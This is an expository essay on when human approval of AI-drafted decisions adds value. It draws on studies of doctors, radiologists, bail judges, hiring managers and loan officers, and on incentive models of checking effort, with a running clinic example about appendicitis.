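In practice an approver rarely knows exactly how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who knows how reliable their own judgment is and can easily compare the AI's predictions with it, but doesn't know how closely those predictions track the truth. This is realistic because predictions can take much longer to check than to make. A scientist can ask an AI to forecast the results of a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but running them takes years.

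If the person knew precisely how the AI's predictions related to the truth, any new information in them would be useful. Without that knowledge, Byun and Wilder look for a rule that beats the person's own judgment however good or bad the AI is within some plausible range. They prove that such a rule exists if the AI's predictions track the truth at least a little and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If they do, a guaranteed gain requires a better AI or a less accurate person, and this requirement grows in direct proportion to how much error they share.

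They then measured shared error as the correlation between human errors and those of a GPT-5 model. It was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.216 on 43 survey experiments in social science. They also tried prompts that told the model to disagree, to correct likely human errors or to rely on different information. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

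The figure of 0.963 probably overstates how similar the two forecasters' reasoning is. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast near 50% is far too low if the event happens and far too high if it doesn't, so two cautious forecasters will make matching errors even if they share no evidence. The models are also no longer current, and neither task is medical.

The same mathematics applies when the roles are reversed, which may be more common under approval. A clinic may have tested its AI carefully against known outcomes but have no comparable data on its doctors. Byun and Wilder's result implies that the clinic can count on a gain from approval only if the doctors' errors differ enough from the AI's. If a patient describes the pain misleadingly and both the AI and the doctor rely on that description, the doctor's approval does not protect against the resulting error.

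### Patients who look identical to the algorithm

Private information is by definition missing from the AI's records, but *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to detect it. The method is to take two patients whose recorded data are identical, so that any algorithm using those data must treat them the same, and check whether the doctor treated them differently and was right to.

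The test pairs up many such patients. For each pair, a computer randomly swaps the two doctors' decisions or leaves them alone, with equal probability, and then recalculates how many decisions were right across the whole set. It repeats this 1,000 times. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the recorded data, the real decisions should do no better than the shuffled ones. If the real decisions nearly always do better, the doctors had some other information that helped.

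The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three hospitals' emergency departments, where doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. It does not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse. A doctor can find this out by asking the patient.

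The score looked better than the doctors on simple accuracy. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% went on to need an urgent procedure, die within 30 days or return after being sent home. Their decisions were right 55% of the time, while admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have missed only slightly more of the patients who came to harm.

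Yet the doctors knew something that the score left out. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, doctors had admitted only one patient and only one had a bad outcome. The admitted patient was the one with the bad outcome in 42 of those 44 pairs, a split that would almost never occur by chance.

Admission itself could have affected the outcomes, since a patient already in the hospital can more easily get an urgent procedure. The researchers think this problem is limited, because a different specialist decided on the procedure and because they counted discharged patients who later returned. The test is also not evidence against a better algorithm with more data. Adding blood thinners to the score, for example, would remove that part of the doctors' advantage.

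In a follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) divided 2,893 of the same patients into 669 groups with identical inputs, most with only a handful of people. These groups are enough to show that doctors add information on average, but not to tell which patients benefit. When the researchers grouped patients by overall risk score instead, the doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes at most levels of the score.

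For data such as X-rays, where no two patients match exactly, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, loosen the requirement. They group patients whom no algorithm in a chosen set can usefully tell apart, then check whether human judgments still predict outcomes within the group. They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, with eight leading algorithms and three radiologists looking for a partly or fully collapsed lung. On average the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms predicted a collapse in the same 148 patients (29.6%), and within this group the radiologists could partly distinguish the patients who had one from those who did not. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no private information and must have been reading the image differently from the algorithms.

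An approver can pass such a test and still add no value. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but wrongly cleared 17 of the 106. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, following this radiologist would prevent 18 false alarms but add 17 misses, which are as bad as 85 false alarms. The best policy would be to ignore the radiologist and treat all 148 patients as positive. The radiologist's judgments contain real information, but v(H|A) in this group would be zero because that information isn't strong enough to change the decision.

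### Advising someone who knows more

The discussion so far has left out the AI draft's influence on the approver who judges it. Even drafts that are usually right can make a well-informed doctor's decisions worse.

Suppose the examining doctor from the opening example becomes less confident after reading "treat at home", and drops 3 of the 8 correct suspicions and 6 of the 9 false ones. The doctor now makes 92 correct decisions out of 100 instead of 89, but the cost rises from 19 to 28 because the doctor misses five appendicitis cases instead of two. The clinic would have done better to hide the draft until after the examination.

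McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) build a general model of this problem in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. An algorithm sees some facts about a case and can recommend either of two actions or make no recommendation. The person sees the recommendation, may have private information, and decides. The model assumes that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from the recommended action, which rules out perverse responses such as always doing the opposite. The person therefore either complies or does what they would have done with no recommendation.

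A recommendation changes the outcome only when the person complies and would otherwise have decided differently. McLaughlin and Spiess split the total effect of recommendations into two parts. The first is the effect recommendations would have if people followed all of them and decided the remaining cases as they do now. The second comes from how people actually respond. It can be positive, as when a doctor rejects a bad recommendation because of something the AI didn't know, or negative, as when a doctor rejects a good one.

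A designer can often estimate the first part from past records, but the second usually requires a trial. A recommendation's effect also depends on what the AI recommends in other cases. If it recommended home treatment for every patient, doctors would soon stop treating that recommendation as evidence about any one of them.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested these ideas in an online experiment. Each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. The most successful algorithm assumed that people follow advice selectively, when they are unsure. People using it did better than people without help and better than the best algorithm did alone. This is uncommon: in a review of 53 articles that McLaughlin and Spiess cite, people with algorithmic help beat both unaided people and the algorithm in only 16. However, the decisions carried no risk to anyone, and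 the participants had no professional training to rely on.

In the clinic, making no recommendation would mean sending the doctor the transcript with the diagnosis left blank. The usual approval process lacks this option because it always includes a draft. The model supports leaving the diagnosis out in cases where doctors tend to be right and the AI's draft would lead them to change their minds.

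### More data against better context

Doctors often say that talking to a patient brings up an unusual fact that changes their assessment. In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) examine this claim mathematically. They compare an algorithm that uses a long, fixed list of facts about everyone with a human who uses a short list chosen for each person. To favour the human, they assume that the conversation always turns up the facts that help that person most.

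The algorithm's evaluation still tends to be more accurate. When nobody knows in advance which unusual facts matter, the expected benefit of choosing them individually shrinks towards zero as the number of possible facts grows. In one version, the human sees 10% of the facts and the algorithm sees 90%, and someone who wants an accurate evaluation should prefer the algorithm when there are at least 14 facts. An unusual fact can be decisive for a particular patient, but on average this doesn't happen often enough to make up for the evidence the human never sees.

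This is a good argument against a vague appeal to the human touch. It is much weaker against the doctor who examines an abdomen. Iakovlev and Liang note that their result can fail when only a few facts matter, or when people already know which ones do, and medicine has known for a long time that tenderness in the lower right abdomen matters. They also set aside information that the algorithm cannot obtain, which is exactly what the examination supplies. (Whether a doctor may properly rely on such information if nobody else can check it is a different question.)

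An approver has the strongest case for overriding an AI's draft when they can name evidence the AI lacked and explain why it matters. A doctor who felt the patient's abdomen go rigid has a better reason to override than one who has only a general sense that patients are more than their data.

### 461 visits to a virtual clinic

A study at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles, closely resembles the running case. Patients of its virtual urgent care service first answered an AI's questions in a structured chat. When the AI's confidence was high enough, it suggested a diagnosis and treatment, and then a physician held the visit and made the final decision. The study, *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), reviewed 461 visits by adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms in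 June and July 2024.

The AI and the treating physician agreed in 56.8% of visits. Other physicians graded the recommendations and rated the AI's as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' in 67.1%. The AI's recommendation was better in 20.8% of visits, the treating physician's was better in 11.3%, and the two were equal in quality in about two thirds.

If physicians had always replaced the AI's recommendation with their own, they would have made care worse nearly twice as often as they improved it. If they had overridden the AI only when their own recommendation was better, they would have improved care in 11.3% of visits without making it worse in any. The averages alone can't show how close real physicians could get to this.

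They do suggest where the improvements would come from. The AI was better at noticing critical red flags and following treatment guidelines. Physicians were better at adapting when new information came up during the visit. Joshua Pevnick, one of the study's authors, said in a statement from Cedars-Sinai that physicians also got a more complete history from patients. UCSF CODEX's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality*, a commentary on the study, adds that physicians did better when a case required a physical examination. So the physicians' advantage lay largely in information that the AI could not learn from the initial chat, though a follow-up chat might capture some of it.

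The study has serious limitations. Nobody knows whether the physicians had looked at the AI's recommendations, so they may not have been reviewing drafts. The AI's developer paid for the study, and the graders knew which recommendations came from the AI. The sample also excluded visits in which the AI's confidence was low, where a physician might be expected to add the most.

### The radiology experiment and what followed

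The best-known attempt to measure private information directly is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 cases and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. Sometimes they saw an AI's predictions, sometimes the patient's clinical history, sometimes both and sometimes neither. The AI had no access to the history, so only the radiologists could contribute that information.

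The history improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues attributed this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Amin and colleagues later built the second error, called correlation neglect, into their model. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these errors could be corrected, a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's colleagues on the study, and the physician Eric Topol later argued for a clear separation of roles, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

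The experiment supports the idea that private information has value. It is weaker evidence about how today's approvers behave, because its AI produced probabilities rather than a finished report and the radiologists had no time to get used to it.

Later work also questions Agarwal and colleagues' description of radiologists' errors. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, showed them an AI's opinion and let them revise their answer. Two alternative models predicted these revisions better than the one Agarwal and colleagues had used for radiologists. People hardly changed their answers when the AI confirmed a confident judgment, and on average changed them most when it contradicted one. If doctors behave similarly, a draft diagnosis of gastroenteritis would most influence a doctor who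 was nearly certain of appendicitis. However, guessing ages is very different from radiology, and these participants had no private information.

Radiologists in a real hospital system did change their behaviour over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 of them through more than 100,000 scans as the system introduced an AI to detect pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as closely, especially since the number of scans each of them read per month nearly doubled. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all.

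Goldsmith-Pinkham also looked at follow-up scans done within 30 days after radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found. In 54% of these scans, neither the radiologist nor the AI saw a clot. Some of the clots may never have existed, which would make the override a mistake. Others may have been real, as the radiologist thought, and dissolved with treatment.

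## Whether approval may rest on information only the human has

A doctor who examines a patient may learn a fact that makes an AI's draft wrong. The doctor can then correctly override the draft for a reason that appears nowhere in the AI's transcript. Whether this is acceptable depends a good deal on why the AI lacks the information, because the same cause often prevents other people from checking that information.

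### Why the AI doesn't have it

In the simplest case, the doctor observes something directly, such as the patient's abdominal muscles tightening when pressed. The AI lacks this fact only because nobody has entered it. The doctor can type "guarding in the lower right abdomen", ask for a new draft, and tell the patient. A reviewer a year later can't repeat the exam but can compare the entry with what a surgeon found the next day.

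Tacit knowledge is harder to pass on because the person who has it can't fully put it into words. An experienced doctor may feel that a patient looks wrong without being able to say how. Lenders call such impressions soft information and try to "harden" them into data. An AI may also pick up some of this information indirectly through related facts, according to the slides for one lending study, *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026). The lender's model used 20,000 variables. The rest is difficult to teach an AI. Baum, Kiener and colleagues observe in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that a human subordinate absorbs an organisation's unwritten knowledge through training and conversation, while an AI agent does not learn this way and needs people to spell things out. The doctor can at least record the impression, and how strong it was, before anyone knows the outcome. Telling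 the patient "I was worried by how you looked" is honest, but it gives the patient little to dispute.

Sometimes a rule or a promise forbids the human from sharing information. Lawyers have privileged conversations, judges see sealed records, and officials see classified material. At the clinic, a patient's husband might phone and say, in confidence, that she always plays down pain. The doctor could reasonably call her in because of that. But the AI writes the message to the patient, so entering the husband's remark could reveal to her what he wanted kept from her. The doctor could still share the remark with a colleague bound by the same confidence.

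The last kind is what the patient or client wants. Suppose a patient tells the doctor that she lives alone, two hours from a hospital, and would much rather make a wasted trip than risk a rupture at home. This changes how bad each error would be, though not the chance that she has appendicitis. If a miss is ten times as bad for her as a needless visit, instead of five times, the threshold for overriding falls from a one-in-six chance of appendicitis to one in 11, or about 9%. An ordinary 10% risk is then enough to call her in. Such information is usually the easiest to share, because the patient already knows it, the AI could have asked for it, and the doctor can write it down.

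### The case for unshared grounds

If approvers could act only on the information the AI had, they could do no more than correct its interpretation of that information. A clinic that wants doctors to do more than this has to let them use what they learn elsewhere.

A doctor also has a duty to the patient to act on information received in confidence, though this need not involve publishing it. A doctor who has good reason to suspect appendicitis, but sends "treat at home" anyway because the reason is confidential, has put a tidy record ahead of the patient's safety.

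Strictly requiring explanations could also make the record worse. A doctor who must justify every override in words may ignore a sound impression, or may act on it but write down a more respectable reason. In the second case, reviewers would be checking a reason that was not the basis for the decision.

### The case against

An outside reviewer can hardly tell a professional's private knowledge from bias, habit or error. Alur and colleagues mention a study in which judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team had lost unexpectedly. The judges presumably believed they were responding to the cases in front of them. If one of them had overridden an algorithm and cited "my assessment of the defendant", a reviewer could not have known that the loss had influenced that assessment.

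The affected person has a different complaint, which is that they can't correct a claim they never hear. The husband at the clinic may be mistaken or lying. A sealed report may describe another man with the same name. A patient who learns the reason can answer it, and even a truthful, unbiased doctor can't answer it for her.

This second objection is stronger when the override harms the person more. If the doctor calls a patient in for a reason he can't disclose, she loses an afternoon. A judge who jails someone for an undisclosed reason takes away their liberty, and assuring them that the judge is experienced seems a poor substitute for letting them reply.

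### Hiring managers and bail judges

If people's unshared reasons for overriding a recommendation mostly reflected knowledge, overrides should improve results. Two well-known studies tested this using simple scores rather than drafts by language models, so they are better evidence about human discretion than about current AI.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they chose. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant and left a better-rated one unhired. In a typical pool, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions.

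Introducing the test made new workers stay about 25% longer, which matters in a job where the median worker leaves after 99 days. Across 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with stays that were 6% to 7% shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer. Applicants whom a manager passed over for a red-rated candidate and then hired in a later month stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red-rated worker. At the firms that measured output per hour, exceptions did not bring in noticeably more productive workers either.

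Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where a green applicant turned one down. They also did not assign discretion at random. The managers may have known something useful, but the result implies that bias and mistakes outweighed it. These managers judged people from résumés and interviews and generally did not supervise them afterwards, whereas a doctor who feels a patient's abdomen gets information more directly.

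*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) looked more closely at individual differences, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release.

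A strict judge will depart from the algorithm even if both rank defendants in the same order. To separate strictness from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. They also couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But court schedules assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants who had come before more lenient judges.

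On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. Judges who beat the algorithm and judges who didn't overrode it about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so the difference probably lay in how they used information the algorithm didn't use. In a survey about when they impose money bail, the more skilled judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled gave far more to demographic factors such as race. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats the finding about skilled judges as suggestive because the sample of 62 judges is small.

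The bail judges in this court usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, so little of their information was private. McLaughlin and Spiess assume in their model that the algorithm can never observe what the human knows, which is realistic for an unspoken impression but less so for facts in a report. Besides the algorithm's scores, the report gave the defendant's race, housing situation and detailed charges, along with any signs of mental illness that a court officer had noted. The algorithm did not use these facts, but any reviewer could have read them. Even so, nobody could tell good overrides from bad ones by reading the report, because the judges differed in how they interpreted it.

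### Newer evidence

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are more favorable to human discretion, mostly in work where people gather facts that the algorithm doesn't use. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills report a randomized trial in child protection, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers had minutes to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20, based on past records, for how likely a child was to enter foster care. The teams also had the new allegation.

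Access to the score cut children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21% without increasing the number of investigations. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them effort in reviewing a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score also did better than the score alone would have. This estimate is less certain than the other findings because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided by itself.

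In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) applied a version of Alur and colleagues' test to records of 5,269 meetings with college advisers at Georgia State University. The advisers chose among 20 kinds of action, such as correcting a student's timetable or suggesting career counselling. For five kinds, their choices were related to students' later results in ways that the recorded data could not explain. The researchers estimate that two out of three interventions were plausibly based on context the algorithm lacked, and advisers' comments mention money troubles and personal circumstances. They also prove that such data alone can never establish expertise. If an adviser noticed that a student was struggling and took an action that did no good, the records would still show a relationship between the action and the student's results.

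In a field experiment in Senegal (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*), tax inspectors selected half of the country's annual audits and an algorithmic risk score selected the other half. The score's audits uncovered 47% less evasion than the inspectors' did. The inspectors may have known more about their taxpayers than the thin official data showed, or they may have worked harder on cases they had picked themselves. They were also less likely to carry out the audits the score selected.

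How much a loan officer adds to an AI's recommendations seems to depend on the officer as well as the information. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that officers added more profit beyond the recommendations when they collected and used more soft information, and less when they were tired, distrusted algorithms, or had interests that conflicted with the lender's.

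An approver can also have the decisive evidence and not use it. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI wrongly labelled fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. Physicians had the information to see that the labels made no difference, but kept trusting them. In the second experiment, the physicians also failed to notice that the treatment did nothing for anyone.

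### Keeping a reason from the AI but not from every reviewer

Together, these results support letting approvers rely on reasons they haven't shared, but not accepting those reasons unchecked. A middle position would let an approver withhold a reason from the AI, and if necessary from the affected person, provided the approver leaves some way for another human to check it.

The lightest requirement is to record the type of reason. The clinic could ask the doctor to mark each override as an examination finding, a general impression, confidential information or the patient's preference. The bail court had a similar requirement for its pretrial officers, who could recommend departing from the algorithm only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. Recording only the type protects the secret but reveals little about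 any single case. At Georgia State, the list of actions showed what an adviser had done, but only free-text comments showed why. A doctor could also learn to tick "confidential" to avoid questions.

For that reason, a second professional with access should review some of the confidential cases in full. The child-protection teams went further by having several people hear the grounds before the decision. The second professional can ask whether the husband's phone call happened and whether it justified the override. But a colleague with the same training may share the same prejudice, and the patient still has no chance to reply.

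The clinic can also compare overrides with outcomes, which works even for impressions that nobody can articulate. Suppose that 10% of all patients with a "treat at home" draft have appendicitis, and that a doctor calls in ten of them on a general impression. Two turn out to have it. That is twice the usual rate, but a doctor choosing at random would find two or more about a quarter of the time. If the doctor calls in 40 and eight have appendicitis, the rate is the same, but luck would produce a result that good only about 4% of the time. The impression then very probably contains information. (Showing that it reliably clears the one-in-six threshold would take many more cases.)

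Even with an average of about 600 cases per bail judge, Angelova and colleagues found most individual estimates too imprecise to show how a particular judge had performed. Outcomes can also mislead when they leave out what the person wanted. If a dying patient refuses hospital and the doctor respects that, the case will still count as a failure in a tally of missed diagnoses.

What reviewers reward also matters. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct barely changed. This scrutiny gave judges a reason to follow the algorithm without making them better at recognizing when it was wrong.

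### A client's confidence

Suppose a lawyer is defending a house seller whose buyer accuses her of hiding damp. An AI reads the emails and surveys and drafts the argument that she learned of the damp only after the sale. Nothing in the file contradicts this, but she has told the lawyer in confidence that a builder warned her by phone a month before the sale.

The lawyer has to reject the draft. Signing it would mean vouching for a claim the lawyer believes is false, and explaining the rejection to the court or the buyer would betray the client. So the lawyer drops the argument and defends the case another way, perhaps by arguing that the buyer's own survey had mentioned damp.

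Whether to tell the AI depends on where the information would go. If the firm's system keeps client material secure and the client agrees, the lawyer can enter the fact, and later drafts will avoid the problem. Otherwise the lawyer can give an instruction without the reason. Baum and colleagues propose governing AI agents through rules and constraints that people set in advance, and "make no claim about when the client learned of the damp" would be one such constraint. The instruction would still hint at the fact, as would an entry marked "client confidence" in a log that the buyer's lawyers might obtain, so both the instruction and the log belong in the confidential file.

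Another lawyer at the firm can usually review the decision under the same duty of confidence. The objection about hidden reasons is weak here because the client, whose defence has changed, supplied the reason herself. If the lawyer misunderstood her, she can say so. Comparing the override with the outcome would be useless, because nobody will find out how the case would have gone with the other argument, and a win based on a false claim would not show that the lawyer was wrong to reject it.

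The example becomes much harder if the lawyer heard about the phone call from the builder, who is also a client of the firm. The lawyer can't tell the seller why her best argument was dropped, so the seller can't answer the builder's account, which may be untrue. A colleague on her case can't review the decision without learning the builder's secret, although the firm's ethics adviser could perhaps review it. The lawyer may have to stop acting for the seller. It is much easier to justify keeping a reason confidential from outsiders than from the client whose case depends on it.

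### When the human can't follow the AI's evidence

Approvers face the reverse problem when a draft rests on evidence they can't assess. For example, the clinic's AI might draft "treat at home" because of a pattern across thousands of measurements in the patient's records. A doctor couldn't read them all in a working day and wouldn't know how to weigh them.

By Zheng and colleagues' standard, this approval would not be substantive, because the doctor can't inspect the evidence. That standard seems too strict for some drafts. Doctors already act on blood tests whose chemistry they could not reproduce, because laboratories have checked the tests against known outcomes and doctors know roughly when the tests fail. The doctor could approve the AI's draft on a similar basis if the clinic had tested the system on comparable patients. The approval would then mean that the system is reliable and that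 the doctor sees no reason to distrust it in this case, not that the doctor has weighed the evidence.

A legal argument is different, because a lawyer can't use a track record to verify the particular case it cites. If the AI relies on a judgment in a language the lawyer can't read, the lawyer needs a colleague or translator who can.

Even with a well-tested system, the doctor needs to know what kinds of information went into the draft to avoid counting any of it twice. Grimon and Mills think it helped that the social workers understood what their score was based on.

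An explanation from the AI doesn't solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues note that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. In August 2026, Digital Health Insights described a study in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images, and explanations sometimes did more harm than good. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. An experienced doctor is in much the same position as a layperson when the AI relies on thousands of measurements that no human can interpret.

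## How effort and incentives shape approval, and how the step can be designed

An approver may know something the AI doesn't, have the authority to act on it, and still sign the draft without checking. Checking takes time and concentration, and the approver often gets little in return. Economists studied this problem in companies long before AI systems drafted conclusions.

### Formal and real authority

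In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole published a model of a boss and a subordinate choosing a project. The boss has formal authority, the right to decide. Both can put effort into finding out which project is best. If the boss finds out, the boss chooses that project. Otherwise, the boss will usually accept an informed subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could go badly wrong and they want roughly the same things. In those cases the subordinate has real authority, even though the boss formally approves the project.

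Suppose the boss becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. The subordinate then effectively decides in (1 − E) × e of cases. The boss's gain from being informed is (1 − α × e) × B, where B is the value to the boss of the boss's favourite project and α is the chance that the subordinate's favourite is the same project. If e and α are both 0.5, the gain is 0.75B. If the subordinate is informed 95% of the time and shares the boss's favourite 90% of the time, the gain drops below 0.15B. A competent and loyal subordinate therefore acquires real authority without any change in the rules, because the boss has less reason to become informed.

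If a doctor at the abdominal-pain clinic properly investigates one draft in five, the AI effectively decides the other four, even though the doctor's name is on all five. This can be a reasonable use of the doctor's time, but it becomes a problem when the clinic, the patient and the regulator all believe the doctor decided.

Real authority also comes from proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, as Park points out in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026). If the clinic's draft compares only gastroenteritis and food poisoning, a busy doctor may choose carefully between them and never think of appendicitis.

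This can happen even if the AI has no ambitions of its own, and the company that trained it may hold the effective control. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after the training that gives a model its values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. The scenarios were management decisions rather than medical ones, but a clinic that buys a commercial model is in a similar position because it can rewrite its prompts but can't undo the vendor's training.

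### Why a better AI can make people try less

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who checks a lot discourages the subordinate from finding things out. Frequent checking can also discourage people who work with software, though it has no such effect on the software itself.

Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans modelled an employer who can give a decision either to an AI or to an employee. The employee must put in effort to learn which choices work, and has less reason to do so if the AI will decide anyway. According to Espinal Maya's summary in *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), an employer who wants that effort may refuse to hand decisions to the AI even when the AI performs better.

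For example, suppose a doctor who decides every case can catch one extra case of appendicitis a month by spending an hour a week finding out what happened to earlier patients. The clinic then gives four fifths of the cases to a more accurate AI. The same hour now catches one extra case of appendicitis every five months, and the doctor may reasonably stop. Decisions improve in the cases the AI takes over, but the doctor gets worse at the rest, which may well be the hardest.

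Unlike the employee in this model, who loses decisions outright, an approver formally keeps them all. But an approver who expects to accept nearly every draft has almost the same reason to let the skill lapse. It is unclear how often this happens. Espinal Maya reviewed 120 papers on how workplaces combine people and AI, and only 14 had direct evidence on who holds the authority to decide.

### The price of checking

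Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that even a perfectly rational, well-informed person will sometimes accept AI advice that is worse than their own judgment. In their model, a correct decision earns the person a reward γ and a wrong one costs a penalty β. The person can accept the AI's answer for free or work out their own at an effort cost λ. The AI's answer is right with probability P(AI) and the person's own answer with probability P(H). Comparing the two expected payoffs, the person accepts whenever

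P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β).

If the effort cost λ were zero, people would follow whichever source was more accurate. With a reward of 1, a penalty of 1 and an effort cost of 0.2, the last term is 0.1, so a doctor who would be right 95% of the time will accept any draft that is at least 85% likely to be right. If the penalty were 9, the term would shrink to 0.02 and the doctor would accept only drafts that were at least 93% likely to be right. Requiring doctors to justify overrides in writing, but not approvals, raises λ and so leads them to accept drafts that are less likely to be right.

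The reward and penalty in this formula are the approver's own, and they may be much smaller than what is at stake for the patient. In the earlier example with 100 patients, a physical examination reduced the expected harm by 0.31 points per patient. If the doctor feels a tenth of that harm, through conscience, complaints and reputation, they will examine a patient only when the effort is less than 0.031 points, although the examination is worth doing for any effort up to 0.31 points. When the effort is between those two figures, a rational doctor approves the draft without examining the patient, and patients are worse off as a result.

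A better AI makes this gap harder to close. If only 5 of the 100 patients had appendicitis instead of 10, approving every draft would cause 25 points of harm. An equally accurate examination would miss one case and wrongly flag 9.5 patients on average, for a total of 14.5 points. The examination would then prevent 10.5 points of harm instead of 31, so halving the AI's errors would reduce the benefit of examining by about two thirds.

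The model is crude because it only lets the doctor accept a draft or start from scratch, while a real doctor can also skim the transcript or check one doubtful sentence. But the model explains why training people to be more vigilant, or telling them that the AI makes mistakes, may have little effect, since the doctor may already know exactly how often it makes them.

### Paying people to decide for themselves

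To reward effort, Holstein and colleagues add a bonus for people who work out their own answer and get it right. In theory, a bonus of λ/P(H) exactly offsets the temptation to accept the AI's answer, where λ is the effort cost and P(H) is the probability that the person is right. If the effort cost is 0.2 and the person is right 80% of the time, the bonus is 0.25.

An experiment tested bonuses on 180 people recruited online, who had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted pictures. Each picture came with an AI's answer and confidence level, and participants could either accept the answer or solve the picture alone. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. Another earned 3 pence, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had solved the picture themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, but their bonus was 6 pence and available only when the AI's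 confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct on pictures where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Pictures finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

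Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer. But the bonus on every picture did not make them more accurate, because many people seem to have pressed "solve" and then copied the AI. Some of those matching answers must have been honest agreement, but participants also described pressing "solve" for the money. One admitted to usually choosing "solve" for the sake of the bonus, even when the AI's answer was right.

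The targeted bonus worked better, and its largest gain came on the pictures where human judgment was most useful. Holstein and colleagues report a statistically significant overall effect on accuracy, but it was only 0.09 standard deviations. Distinguishing an effect that small from chance would normally take around 2,000 people per group, and these groups had 60. People with the targeted bonus also found the work more demanding and finished fewer pictures. Multiplying accuracy by pictures finished gives about 15 correct answers per person, compared with 16 for people with no bonus.

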